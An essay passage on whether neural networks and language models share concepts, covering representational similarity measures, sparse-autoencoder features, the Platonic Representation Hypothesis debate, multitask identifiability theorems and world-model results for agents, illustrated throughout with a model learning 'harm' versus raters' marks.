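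| Networks compared | Correlation between distances |
|---|---|
| Same encoding, different starting weights | above 0.87 |
| The three light-based encodings, with one another | above 0.8 |
| Light-based encodings with serial numbers | somewhat lower |
| Second experiment: same encoding, 3 to 10 hidden units | about 0.93 on average |
| Second experiment: decimals with serial numbers | about 0.3 |

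In the second experiment, the distances in the hidden layer had a correlation of only 0.23 with the distances between the light measurements, so the networks had not simply copied their inputs. Laakso and Cottrell concluded that individuals with different sense organs and different numbers of neurons may represent the world in similar ways.

The light-based encodings were already similar to one another, so the agreement between them is not very surprising. The serial numbers are a better test of different senses, and with them the correlation fell to about 0.3 in the second experiment. Laakso and Cottrell think shorter training probably caused the drop. Even so, networks that had learned the same five colour names could arrange the samples quite differently.

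Townsend later trained many more networks and got mixed results. The colour networks arranged colours consistently and in ways that matched human judgements. The face networks varied in how far apart they placed different people, and the distances didn't always match which faces people think look alike. Two networks can apparently identify the same person in a picture but differ in which other people they place close to that person.

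### Similar activity or similar meaning?

Fodor and Lepore replied that Laakso and Cottrell had solved the wrong problem. The axes of a neural space are neurons, while the axes of a semantic space are properties such as hardness or weight. A method for finding similar brain states in creatures with different numbers of neurons might be useful, but showing that similar brain states have similar contents requires a further argument.

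They illustrate this with the concept ROCK. Suppose two people agree about where rocks belong on the scales from hard to soft, black to white and heavy to light. Only one of them also has a scale for how alive things are, and that person considers rocks much more alive than turtles. Their concepts match on all the scales they share, but it would be odd to call the two concepts similar.

This example works against Churchland's suggestion that we can compare a small space with the matching part of a larger one. It works less well against Laakso and Cottrell's measure, which uses every unit. Someone who thinks that rocks are alive would probably respond more similarly to rocks and turtles than other people do, and the distances could show this, but only if the test included turtles. A test that used only rocks and minerals might find perfect agreement. So the choice of test inputs now matters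 much as the choice of axes did.

The method also depends on inputs from outside the networks. Laakso and Cottrell know which point in one network corresponds to which point in the other because they gave both networks the same input. A high score is therefore evidence that the two networks organise the same inputs similarly, but not that internal relations alone have given them the same content.

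The distances also don't include what a network does next. Networks A and B could arrange all requests identically, while A refuses the ones near the poison request and B gives them especially detailed answers. In Sellars's terms, the two would respond alike on the way into language but differ on the way out. Neuroscientists use a closely related method, representational similarity analysis, to compare brains with artificial networks. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that it can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about the mechanisms inside the systems they compare.

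### Nearest neighbours or parts?

Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, defends a form of holism based on the way language models place similar words close together. On the view Grindrod developed with two colleagues, a word's meaning depends on how close the word is to other words, not on its location in any particular space. Two models capture a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that it has the same nearest neighbours in both. Because the axes of each space don't matter, models of different sizes can be compared. Grindrod presents this as the picture of meaning built into language models, but doesn't insist that it is also the right theory of human language.

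Grindrod's standard avoids the problem about different axes, but it is coarse. "Dangerous", "toxic" and "injury" could be the nearest neighbours of "harmful" whether a model used the word for HARM or for WHAT RATERS MARK AS HARMFUL.

A different challenge comes from *sparse autoencoders*, networks trained to analyse the activity inside a language model. A sparse autoencoder has a very large set of units and is trained to reproduce the model's activity using only a few of them at a time. It therefore tends to learn recurring patterns, called *features*, many of which are easy to interpret. Researchers at Anthropic found one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the model's responses mentioned the bridge constantly and even identified the model as the bridge.

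With features, a word's meaning might be made of parts. "King" might combine features for being male, royal, a leader and the head of a family. Its meaning would then come from these parts rather than from its closeness to "queen" and "prince". Fodor himself proposed a theory of this sort with Jerrold Katz in 1963 and later argued against it. One of his objections was that if we remove *coloured* from the meaning of "red", no possible meaning seems to be left. Features also come in degrees, and it is unclear what half the usual amount of *royal* would mean.

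Grindrod argues that being able to rebuild a model's activity from features doesn't show that the features are parts of meanings. Someone could print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips. Many strips would be interchangeable, and one could rebuild the words from them, but the strips wouldn't be parts of what the words mean.

The features researchers find don't look much like basic meanings either. A random sample included one for air-conditioning systems and another for aviation rules and pilots' credentials. One set had 34 million features, far more than there are words to explain. Because an autoencoder is pushed to use few features at once, it may learn a feature for women's names other than "Lily", or replace separate features for *blue* and *square* with a single one for blue squares. When Grindrod examined the word "growing" in a sentence from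 *Moby-Dick*, the most active feature was one for the word "grow", which does little to break its meaning into simpler parts.

Grindrod concludes that features are better understood as additional items in the same network of similarities, with neighbours of their own. The features must then be separate items, although the space they belong to is continuous. Grindrod thinks our intuitions support treating them as separate, since we wouldn't expect a third meaning halfway between *salt* and *air-conditioning systems*.

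More recent work gives the idea of parts some support. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) develops an autoencoder whose features are easier to tell apart, and compares those features with HowNet, a database in which experts have broken concepts down into simple elements of meaning. A few features each matched one element, but more often an element corresponded to several features from different layers of the model. So features may be parts of meanings that people would recognise, though usually smaller parts than a human expert would list. If harm is like most of these elements, a developer who compares two models by looking for a single "harm feature" in each could easily miss what they have in common.

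### Do capable models become more alike?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. It holds that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from images and others from text. One suggested reason is that few representations work well for many tasks at once. If the hypothesis is right, capable models might arrive at similar concepts without much engineering.

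Huh and colleagues' main evidence comes from pictures with captions. For each picture, they find the k other pictures that a vision model places closest to it. They then find the k other captions that a language model places closest to the picture's own caption. If k is 3 and two of the three captions belong to pictures among the three found, the overlap is two thirds. The average overlap across all the pairs gives a score for the two models, and this score was found to rise as the models become more capable. Other studies reported a similar rise on "global" measures, which compare the similarities among all the inputs at once.

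Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that a model's size can raise such scores even when there is no real similarity. One cause is width, the number of units in a layer. On a common global measure, *centered kernel alignment*, two unrelated networks score above zero, and this chance score grows with the ratio of units to test inputs. Width affects neighbour overlap much less. With k neighbours and n inputs, the overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1) however wide the networks are, so it would be 1% for 10 neighbours and 1,001 inputs.

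The other cause is depth. Researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304. The best of 2,304 chance scores will usually be higher than the best of 144.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling one model's inputs so that each picture has the wrong caption. They repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers, on many shuffled sets to set a threshold c that chance rarely exceeds. A score s above the threshold becomes (s − c)/(1 − c), and anything lower becomes zero. For example, with a threshold of 0.20, a raw score of 0.30 would become 0.125.

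After this correction, the rise in global similarity largely disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were near neighbours, but not in the exact distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge only on which things are close to each other.

### Neighbours, links and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this comparison changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas the global measures depend on numerical similarities or distances. To separate the two, the paper adds a global measure that also ignores exact distances. It uses a *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. Two models agree to the extent that their trees link the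 same pairs of inputs.

On this measure, vision and language models became more alike as they became more capable, even after Gröger and colleagues' correction. When You and colleagues also required the lengths of the links to match, agreement weakened and the upward trend flattened, both for near neighbours and for the tree. They concluded that models converge on which things are related, locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those things are.

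Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, question how global this evidence is. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. In the models they studied, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that the vision and language trees shared. The agreement between the trees was therefore mostly agreement about nearest neighbours.

Shi and colleagues also question whether the global trend really disappeared. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, correcting the best score over all layers reversed the trend with model size, from 0.68 to −0.85. But when they compared language models at one fixed layer, either the middle or the last, the corrected trend kept its original direction. The correction for searching many layers may have removed a real trend along with a false one, so they regard global convergence as an open question.

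Researchers also disagree about the effect of test size. A 2026 study by Koepke and colleagues found that neighbour overlap collapses when the test set grows, and concluded that the shared structure is coarse. Shi and colleagues reply that a picture's ten nearest neighbours are much closer among a million pictures than among a thousand, so overlap in the larger set requires finer agreement. When they increased the number of neighbours along with the test set, the overlap stayed fairly stable in several of their tests. This weakens the case for a collapse, but it is consistent with the idea that models agree better about broad groupings than about fine distinctions.

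Part of the disagreement comes from the word "similar". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that we can't judge whether models converge until we specify what is being compared and which differences to ignore. If we ignore too many, agreement is guaranteed. Suppose two networks each have at least as many units as there are test inputs, and neither network's response to any input is a weighted sum of its responses to the others. Then some combination of rotating, stretching and shearing will turn one network's responses exactly into the other's, so a measure that ignores these changes will count the two as identical. If we instead require the distances between responses to match exactly, models with different widths and training generally won't count as similar.

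Agreement between models about which items are near neighbours has held up best under scrutiny, and Grindrod's view requires this kind of agreement. The fit is imperfect because Grindrod's neighbours are words, while these tests mostly compare pictures with captions. Still, a holist who accepts Grindrod's standard has some evidence that capable models come to share more of what matters to meaning.

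### Agreement about most things

Models might agree because they have all learned about the same world, or because they learned from similar data. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier work attributes convergence partly to shared training data, scale and training objectives. If so, models may share mistakes as well as knowledge, like the two models trained on the same raters' marks. Agreement between models trained on marks from separate teams would be better evidence, though both teams might know too little chemistry to recognise a dangerous request in technical jargon.

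Two models can differ on the cases that matter and still have a high neighbour overlap, because the score is an average over inputs. Suppose a test has 1,000 requests, ten of which are dangerous requests written in jargon. One model places these ten near other dangerous requests, and the other places them near ordinary chemistry homework. If the models agree on every neighbour of the other 990 requests and on none of the neighbours of these ten, their overlap is 0.99.

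Laakso and Cottrell's measure would have a similar weakness. The 1,000 requests form 499,500 pairs, and only 9,945 of these, about 2%, include any of the ten. The distances between requests in the other 98% of pairs could match exactly.

Fodor and Lepore's point about respects suggests a better test. The respect that matters here is how the models treat the raters' mistakes. The developer can therefore ask chemists to find dangerous requests that the raters missed, and calculate the overlap for those requests separately. In this example, the overlap would be zero.

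## Does training on more tasks force a network to find what lies behind them?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that models trained on different data might still develop similar representations if only a few representations work well for the tasks we give them. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so a network that has to do more tasks has fewer ways to succeed. The paper calls this the *multitask scaling hypothesis* and counts ordinary language modelling as training on many tasks, because predicting the next word may require finishing a sum in one text and naming a capital city in another.

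Adding task C can't increase the number of successful representations, because any representation that solves tasks A, B and C also solves A and B. But it may not reduce that number either, just as adding more truths of arithmetic didn't exclude the stray numbers. Even if only a few representations remain, they needn't capture whatever produced the data.

*Latent variables* are factors that produce the data but that the learner doesn't receive directly. A request's actual harmfulness would be a latent variable for a model that receives only requests and raters' marks. *Identifiability* theorems give the conditions under which the data and tasks are enough to recover such variables, meaning that every solution that fits perfectly gives the same variables, apart from stated differences such as their order.

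### Locating a hidden point

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, prove a theorem of this kind. A network receives a series of noisy readings of a hidden point's position in a space of D dimensions. A fixed function scrambles each reading first, so the network never receives the coordinates themselves. The scrambling destroys no information, because different readings always have different scrambled forms. In two dimensions, each task corresponds to a straight line, and the network has to give the probability that the point lies on a particular side of that line. The network does all the tasks at once.

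The theorem has three conditions:

1. The network's answers are optimal, so each one is the correct probability given the readings so far.
2. The readings contain some noise.
3. The tasks span the space, which means that they ask about D independent directions. This takes at least D tasks.

Under these conditions, the network's internal state must contain the best estimate of the point's position, meaning the position that makes the readings most probable. If the network uses one of the usual S-shaped functions to turn its internal state into probabilities, a weighted sum of its units' activity closely approximates each coordinate. If the lines are also random and there are many more tasks than dimensions, the network represents different coordinates along perpendicular directions. Researchers call this representation *disentangled*, because one coordinate can change without changing the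 others.

The proof works by turning probabilities into distances. When the estimated position is far from a line, the network should be nearly certain which side the point is on. When the estimate is close to the line, noise could easily have put it on the wrong side, so the network should be less certain. If d is the distance from the estimate to the line, σ is the size of the noise and t is the number of readings, the optimal answer is

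p = Φ(d√t / σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. We can also work backwards from p to d. A network that gives the right probabilities has therefore given us its estimate's distance from every line, and distances from enough lines determine a position. Since the network calculates its answers from its internal state, that state must contain the position too.

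Without the noise, every optimal answer would be 0 or 1. A point just across a line would then get the same answer as a point far beyond it, and the network could answer optimally without keeping track of distances.

### Two coordinates

Suppose the estimated position is (0.3, 0.2) and the uncertainty in each coordinate is 0.1, as it would be after four readings with σ = 0.2. We can calculate the optimal answers to a few tasks and work out what we learn from each one.

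| Task | Optimal answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Is the first coordinate above 0.2? | 84% yes | The first coordinate is 0.3 |
| Is the first coordinate above 0.25? | 69% yes | The first coordinate is 0.3 |
| Is the sum of the coordinates above 0.4? | 76% yes | The sum is 0.5 |

The first answer fits (0.3, 0.2), (0.3, −0.4) and every other point whose first coordinate is 0.3. The second answer adds nothing. Even asking about a hundred different thresholds for the first coordinate would only give a hundred parallel lines, which don't determine the second coordinate. One task about the coordinates' sum does determine it, because 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

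Let the first coordinate be how harmful a request is, and let the second be how harmful the raters think it is. Suppose the two are equal for every request in the training data. Then "Is the sum above 0.4?" has the same answer as "Is harm above 0.2?" and "Is rated harm above 0.2?" All the tasks depend on a single number, and a network that stores only this number can do them all perfectly. Adding more tasks that use the same requests can't separate harm from rated harm.

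This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to points that can vary in every direction. Here the training requests vary along a single line, so the theorem guarantees only that the network finds the position along that line.

Three networks with perfect training scores could still store different numbers for a new request, such as a dangerous one written in technical jargon, with harm at 0.4 and rated harm at −0.3. One network's number might track harm and be 0.4, another's might track the raters' opinion and be −0.3, and a third's might average the two and be 0.05.

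Real raters make mistakes, so harm and rated harm will differ on some training requests. Those requests make it possible to separate the two, but only if the correct answers to some task depend on harm itself. If every label comes from the raters, every task depends only on rated harm, the second coordinate, as with the hundred parallel lines. The company needs requests that the raters misjudged and tasks such as predicting which answers led to injuries.

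### What the trained networks learned

Vafidis and colleagues tested the theorem on recurrent networks, which process readings one at a time and carry an internal state forward, and on small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. After training the networks, they fitted a linear probe to read the hidden point from each network's activity. In two dimensions, they fitted the probe on points in three quarters of the square and tested it on the remaining quarter.

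For the recurrent networks, the probe explained 96% of the variation in the point's position in the quarter it had not learned from, compared with 97% when it had learned from all four quarters. Because of random noise, even a perfect estimator would explain only about 97.6% after 20 readings.

Vafidis and colleagues describe this as out-of-distribution generalisation, but the networks had trained on points from the whole square, and only the probe was new to the final quarter. The result shows that a network represented the point in the same way throughout the region it had trained on, but not that it could handle a new region.

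They then increased the number of dimensions. The networks performed poorly when there were fewer tasks than dimensions and better once there were at least as many. From that point on, the transformers did almost perfectly, while the recurrent networks improved more gradually when there were many dimensions. The number of tasks only had to grow in proportion to the number of dimensions, which is encouraging. One might have expected it to grow exponentially, since a space with more dimensions has many more regions to tell apart.

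Noise mattered as much as the theorem suggests. Recurrent networks trained with more noise did worse on their tasks, with accuracy in the low 90s, but a probe could generalise better from their activity. Training on three tasks with extra noise could work as well as training on twelve with less.

No real network is optimal, and the theory allows for this up to a point. If a network's errors on different tasks are independent and average out to zero, the error in its estimated position shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks would roughly halve it. But adding tasks doesn't reduce errors that all the tasks share. If the same raters label every task and all of them miss the danger in technical jargon, the added tasks will repeat the mistake.

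### Images and maps

Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, looked for the same effect in networks that process images. They used three collections of artificial images with known latent variables, such as an object's position and size. For each collection, they created ten tasks by feeding these variables into neural networks with random weights and using the outputs as the correct answers.

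In almost every comparison, networks trained on all ten tasks scored higher on four standard measures of disentanglement than untrained networks or networks trained on one task. They also kept more information about the images. A decoder could redraw the originals sharply from a multitask network's representation, but only blurrily from a single-task network's.

Maziarka and colleagues also asked whether disentangled representations help a network do many tasks. They gave networks ready-made representations and trained them on the ten tasks. On two collections, networks given the true latent variables had the lowest errors. On the third, those networks had the highest, about 150 compared with 63 for the best learned representation. Maziarka and colleagues call these results inconclusive, but the results weaken the assumption that a network trained to do well must always learn the true variables.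 For some networks and tasks, another representation may be easier to use.

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) reports a more direct test of the multitask scaling hypothesis. The hidden facts were the coordinates of 5,075 cities, and the models were trained on data from seven geometric tasks. Models that learned different tasks arranged the cities differently in their internal representations. When each model learned several tasks, these arrangements became more alike, even between models that had no tasks in common.

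In the less reassuring second half of the study, the researchers trained models on all seven tasks and then used further training to introduce new cities. Some tasks, which they call "divergent", prevented the models from fitting the new cities into the existing map, and the models generalised worse as a result. By analogy, a model could have a well-organised concept of harm and still fail to connect it with a new kind of harm if developers introduced the new kind through an unsuitable task.

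### Recovered up to what?

We could also describe the hidden point (0.3, 0.2) by the sum and difference of its coordinates, (0.5, 0.1). If we rewrite the tasks to match, "Is the first coordinate above 0.2?" becomes "Is half the sum plus half the difference above 0.2?", and the answer stays the same. So the tasks' answers don't determine which pair of coordinates is right. The shuffled readings of "harmful" worked in a similar way. Vafidis and colleagues can give a formula for the original coordinates only because the formula includes the true positions of the lines, so anyone who uses it must already know what each task measures.

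Other theorems give conditions for recovering the latent variables without this knowledge. In *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations*, Chen, Horwood and colleagues (2023) consider tasks whose answers are numbers, each a weighted sum of the same d latent variables plus noise. If d of the tasks have independent weights, successful training recovers the variables up to an invertible *linear map*, which may rotate, stretch or mix them. For example, one such map replaces two variables with their sum and difference, which takes (0.3, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.1). The representation keeps all the information, but no single coordinate has to correspond to harm.

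Chen and colleagues undo the mixing by adding assumptions about causes. In each task, some latent variables help cause the answer and others are effects of it. If this division varies enough from task to task, a second stage of training can separate the variables, leaving only their order and scale unknown. The point (0.3, 0.2) might then come out as (0.4, 0.9), with the coordinates swapped, the 0.2 doubled and the 0.3 tripled.

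Their work on real materials shows that a long list of tasks may contain few independent ones. They trained models to predict 80 properties of 21,263 superconductors. Nobody knows the true latent variables here, so they trained each model five times and measured how well the recovered variables agreed between runs.

| Latent variables in the model | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|
| 5 | 99% |
| 10 | 97% |
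| 20 | 85% |
| 40 | 46% |
| 80 | 49% |

Chen and colleagues take the drop to suggest that the 80 properties amount to at most 10 to 20 independent tasks. Most of the other properties, like the parallel lines, apparently involved combinations of variables that those tasks already covered.

Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning*, also recover the variables up to order and scale, but under different assumptions. They assume that the latent variables are statistically independent and do not follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). They also constrain training so that the components of the network's representation are independent of one another. Without that constraint, they point out, training is not guaranteed to recover the variables in this form.

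Bell curves are excluded because if two independent variables follow bell curves with the same spread, a plot of them is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. If the variables are instead spread evenly over a square, rotating the plot by 45 degrees produces a diamond, so we can tell that the plot has changed.

These assumptions don't suit harm and rated harm, because any competent rater's opinion depends on how harmful the request is. The two variables are therefore far from independent, and a method that requires independent components would have to represent something else, perhaps harm and the raters' error. That could be useful, but only if the raters' error is independent of harm, which it won't be if raters tend to underestimate the harm of the worst requests.

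People often learn concepts by comparing kinds of things, and Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) base a theorem on this in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*. In their example, sharks involve the concepts of a predator, a sleek body and the ocean, while turtles involve a shell and the ocean. Comparing the two classes separates the shell from everything to do with sharks, but it can't separate the predator from the sleek body. With enough variety among classes, and a preference for the fewest links between classes and concepts, one can recover every concept that varies between classes, up to the order of the concepts and a separate transformation of each. If some concepts don't vary enough, the theorem may still cover others.

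A separate transformation could stretch one part of a scale more than another, or reverse it. We might then know the order of requests by harm, but not which end is the more harmful or how much worse one request is than another. Zheng and colleagues' approach also implies that we need classes of requests that involve harm without high ratings, or high ratings without harm. If the two always occur together, comparing classes won't distinguish them.

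*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks that a language model learns from examples in its prompt, without further training. In the paper's simplified mathematical version, all the tasks depend on a few concept coordinates within a much larger space of inputs. Given enough independent tasks and some knowledge of how the inputs vary, one can recover the subspace that contains these coordinates, but the coordinates themselves only up to rotation. With two coordinates, this would be like finding the sheet of paper that a graph is on without finding its axes.

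| Result | Main assumptions | What one can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Vafidis and colleagues | Optimal probabilities, noisy readings, tasks that span the space | The point's position, if one knows what the tasks measure |
| Chen and colleagues, first stage | Answers are weighted sums of latent variables, with as many independent tasks as variables | The variables up to an invertible linear map |
| Chen and colleagues, second stage | Causes and effects of the answer also vary enough between tasks | The variables up to order and scale |
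| Ahuja and colleagues | Independent, non-Gaussian variables, as many tasks as variables, and an added constraint on training | The variables up to order and scale |
| Zheng and colleagues | Varied classes, concepts independent within each class, few links between classes and concepts | Concepts up to order and a separate transformation of each |
| Tang and colleagues | Linear tasks that depend on, and span, a small subspace | The subspace, with its axes free to rotate |

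Even with the strongest of these results, someone still has to work out which variable is harm. If only the order and scale of the variables are unknown, a few clear examples may be enough, as a single known pair was enough to match two people's temperature concepts. If the variables are known only up to a linear map, a developer needs examples that vary in as many independent ways as there are variables. External anchors therefore still matter after training has recovered the right information, because we need them to identify which part of it corresponds to our concept.

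### What an agent's choices reveal

The tasks so far have involved classifying or measuring things, but an agent also has to choose actions for their results. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that achieves enough multi-step goals must have learned a model of how its environment works. They define this *world model* as an estimate of every transition probability, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

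Their method finds this estimate by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door, which opens on 70% of pushes and then swings shut. We give the robot a compound goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways. It can push ten times and have the door open at most r times, or have it open more than r times. The robot has to commit to one with its first action.

When r is 6, the second option is better, because the door has about a 65% chance of opening more than six times. When r is 7, the first option is better, because there is about a 62% chance of at most seven openings. A robot that chooses well will therefore switch from the second option to the first at r = 7. From that switch we can estimate that the door opens about seven times in ten, without examining the robot's internal workings.

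The theorem allows for imperfect agents. It uses a failure rate δ, so an agent with δ = 0.1 achieves every goal with at least 90% of the best possible probability. It also uses the goal's *depth* n, the number of sub-goals that the agent may have to achieve in order. If the true transition probability is P, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For the door, with P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error is about 0.23 at depth 10, 0.07 at depth 100 and 0.02 at depth 1,000. Greater depth can make up for much worse performance, since an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on every goal of depth 1,000 must still have an estimate accurate to within about 0.065.

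The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. Suppose an action causes an accident one time in a thousand. At depth 100, with δ = 0.1, the estimate could be wrong by 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needn't have learned about some rare transitions. This is a serious gap for the concept of harm, since much of the harm developers want to prevent is rare.

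Richens and colleagues prove, however, that even a perfect agent needn't reveal anything about the transition probabilities if it is optimized only for the immediate result of its next action. To open the door now, it only has to choose pushing over pulling, and that choice is best for many different pairs of probabilities.

They also tested a version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents with more training could pursue deeper goals, and the estimates recovered from them became more accurate at roughly the rate in the theorem. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption of reliable success, but a low average failure rate was enough for the method to work in this simple environment.

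The method assumes the goals already have a meaning. The experimenter states them in terms of the environment's true states, and the agent responds to them correctly. If "harmful" and "marked as harmful" were two features of a state, the agent's choices could show how well it predicts each. But the theorem can't explain how the agent's own concept came to be about one rather than the other.

The agent also doesn't need to know which of two simultaneous features causes the other. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can choose perfectly with a model of only how often combinations of features occur. Part of the difference between our two concepts is that harm leads to ratings, but ratings don't make requests harmful. An agent could do well at all these goals without having learned this.

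### Goals about the world and goals about observations

The original theorem covers agents that observe the whole state of their environment and never act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. For agents that act at random, the error still shrinks with depth, but the bound is looser and δ must be below one half. The limit on δ is needed because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two options for the door would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and we could learn nothing about the door from its choices.

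Cifuentes also shows that much simpler choices are enough for agents that don't act at random. We could ask the robot to choose between having the door open several times in a row and having it fail to open once. With P = 0.7, the probability is 0.343 for three openings in a row, 0.24 for four, and 0.3 for one failure. A perfect robot therefore prefers three openings to one failure, but one failure to four openings. From these two choices alone, we can infer that P lies between about 0.68 and 0.72. With longer runs, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n.

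More strangely, the result for partial observation holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which seems to leave it no way of knowing anything about its environment. Cifuentes explains that the goals are still about the true states, so an agent with the best possible success rate must somehow make the right initial choice. After that, it can move at random, since the goals have no deadline, and it may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has.

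Cifuentes points out that if the goals are instead about what the agent observes, the agent doesn't need to know the underlying world at all. Similarly, a model that observes only the raters' marks can avoid bad marks without learning how often its answers injure people. But if we judge the model by the injuries themselves, it must be right about them to succeed consistently.

Another extension, *World Models in Pieces* (2026), accounts for the fact that no real agent is equally good at everything. It ties the guarantee to a single transition, using only goals designed around that transition. This is a more realistic way to apply the idea to a concept such as harm. If a model advised people well about kitchen accidents, that would be evidence that it can predict kitchen accidents, but we would need separate evidence about industrial solvents.

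### Applying the theorems to language models

Vafidis and colleagues suggest that their theorem could explain why large language models develop concepts that people can interpret. Text comes from many kinds of situations, and predicting it well involves many tasks. It also includes material that our company's training data lacked, such as news reports of injuries and complaints about bad moderators. A language model therefore has a better chance of separating harm from rated harm than a model that learned only from marks.

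But the theorem doesn't apply directly, because nobody has shown that a language model meets its conditions. The model's answers aren't optimal across all the tasks, and nobody can list the latent variables behind human writing or check that the tasks span them. If the theorem did apply, it would guarantee only that the information about harm is somewhere in the model's activity, and the model might still act on rated harm.

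Tang and colleagues provide some evidence from real language models. They gave Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, prompts with examples of a relation between facts, then corrupted the examples so that the model could no longer infer the relation from them. At one point in the network, restoring the original activity in a subspace of about 70 of the 4,096 dimensions recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while restoring it outside that subspace recovered none. When they inserted the activity for a different relation, the model's answers shifted towards that relation.

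This is good evidence that the model condenses what the examples have in common into a small part of its activity and uses this part to answer. It doesn't show that any direction in the subspace matches a human concept, and Tang and colleagues don't claim that the subspace contains everything the model uses for these tasks.

The multitask theorems also assume that all the tasks draw on one shared internal state. Vafidis and colleagues stress that the tasks should constrain this state at the same time. When a network is cued to do one task at a time, its representation tends to keep only what that task requires. A prompt often works like such a cue, so a language model may classify a request in one conversation and give safety advice in another. If it used a different internal state for "harmful" in each, every new task might enrich a separate concept, and the constraints would not combine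 to settle the meaning of a single concept.

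## Does a language model use a word consistently enough to have one concept?

Suppose a language model can explain what makes a request harmful and flags most requests for poisons, but doesn't mention the danger when it gives safety advice about a poisonous solvent. It might have a single concept that differs from ours. It might have several local concepts that it expresses with the word "harmful", such as one for flagging requests and another for giving advice. Or it might have our concept and apply it badly, like a doctor who knows the symptoms of appendicitis but misses them when tired.

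The three explanations lead us to expect different things.

| If the model has … | its errors should … | and correcting it in one task should … |
|---|---|---|
| one different concept | follow the same rule in every task | change its answers in every task |
| several local concepts | follow different rules in different tasks | change its answers mainly in that task |
| our concept, badly applied | increase with difficulty and decrease with time or hints | change little, since it already has the right standard |

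### Defining a word and using it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can use the concepts they can define. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, but when asked to use it, the model produced words that didn't rhyme. It then correctly judged that they didn't rhyme.

We normally accept a good definition as evidence of understanding because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define a haiku that way and write haikus with the same mistake. A correct definition rules out this mistake and most others that people make. It is weaker evidence that a model understands, because a model may make mistakes that people don't. The same exam answers can fit many interpretations of a concept, so they show which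 one a person or model has only if that person or model couldn't have the others.

The study covered seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. But even when a model had defined a concept correctly, it misclassified about 28% of examples on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. It also failed about 40% of the tasks that required it to produce or edit an example.

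To test whether the models were at least consistent, Mancoridis and colleagues had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether its output was an example.

| Model | Misclassified examples | Failed to produce a suitable example | Disagreed with its own output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 31% |
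| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 2% |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 made errors about equally often, but DeepSeek-R1's answers almost never contradicted each other. We would expect this consistency if the model had one stable concept that differs slightly from ours, but also if it miscounted syllables in the same way when writing a haiku and when checking one.

GPT-4o's disagreements look more like a sign of several local concepts, and Mancoridis and colleagues take such results to show conflicting notions of the same idea. But people also find it easier to recognise a good sonnet than to write one. A model that writes a bad rhyme and then rejects it may be using one standard throughout and failing to meet it. There would be stronger evidence of several concepts if the model consistently accepted one kind of rhyme when writing and a different kind when judging.

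Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give people the tasks they gave the models. They offer examples of errors that nobody who understood the concept would make. These are convincing for rhymes but less so for psychological biases, where the models had to classify posts from an internet forum. Plenty of people can define the sunk cost fallacy and still disagree about whether a particular post shows it.

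### Newer models and human errors

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, gave twelve tests of this sort to ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The tests covered 491 concepts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when they had to confirm that their own example was valid, but 0.60 when they had to list examples and then check the list. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.91 on the first test and 0.42 on the second, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 and 0.55.

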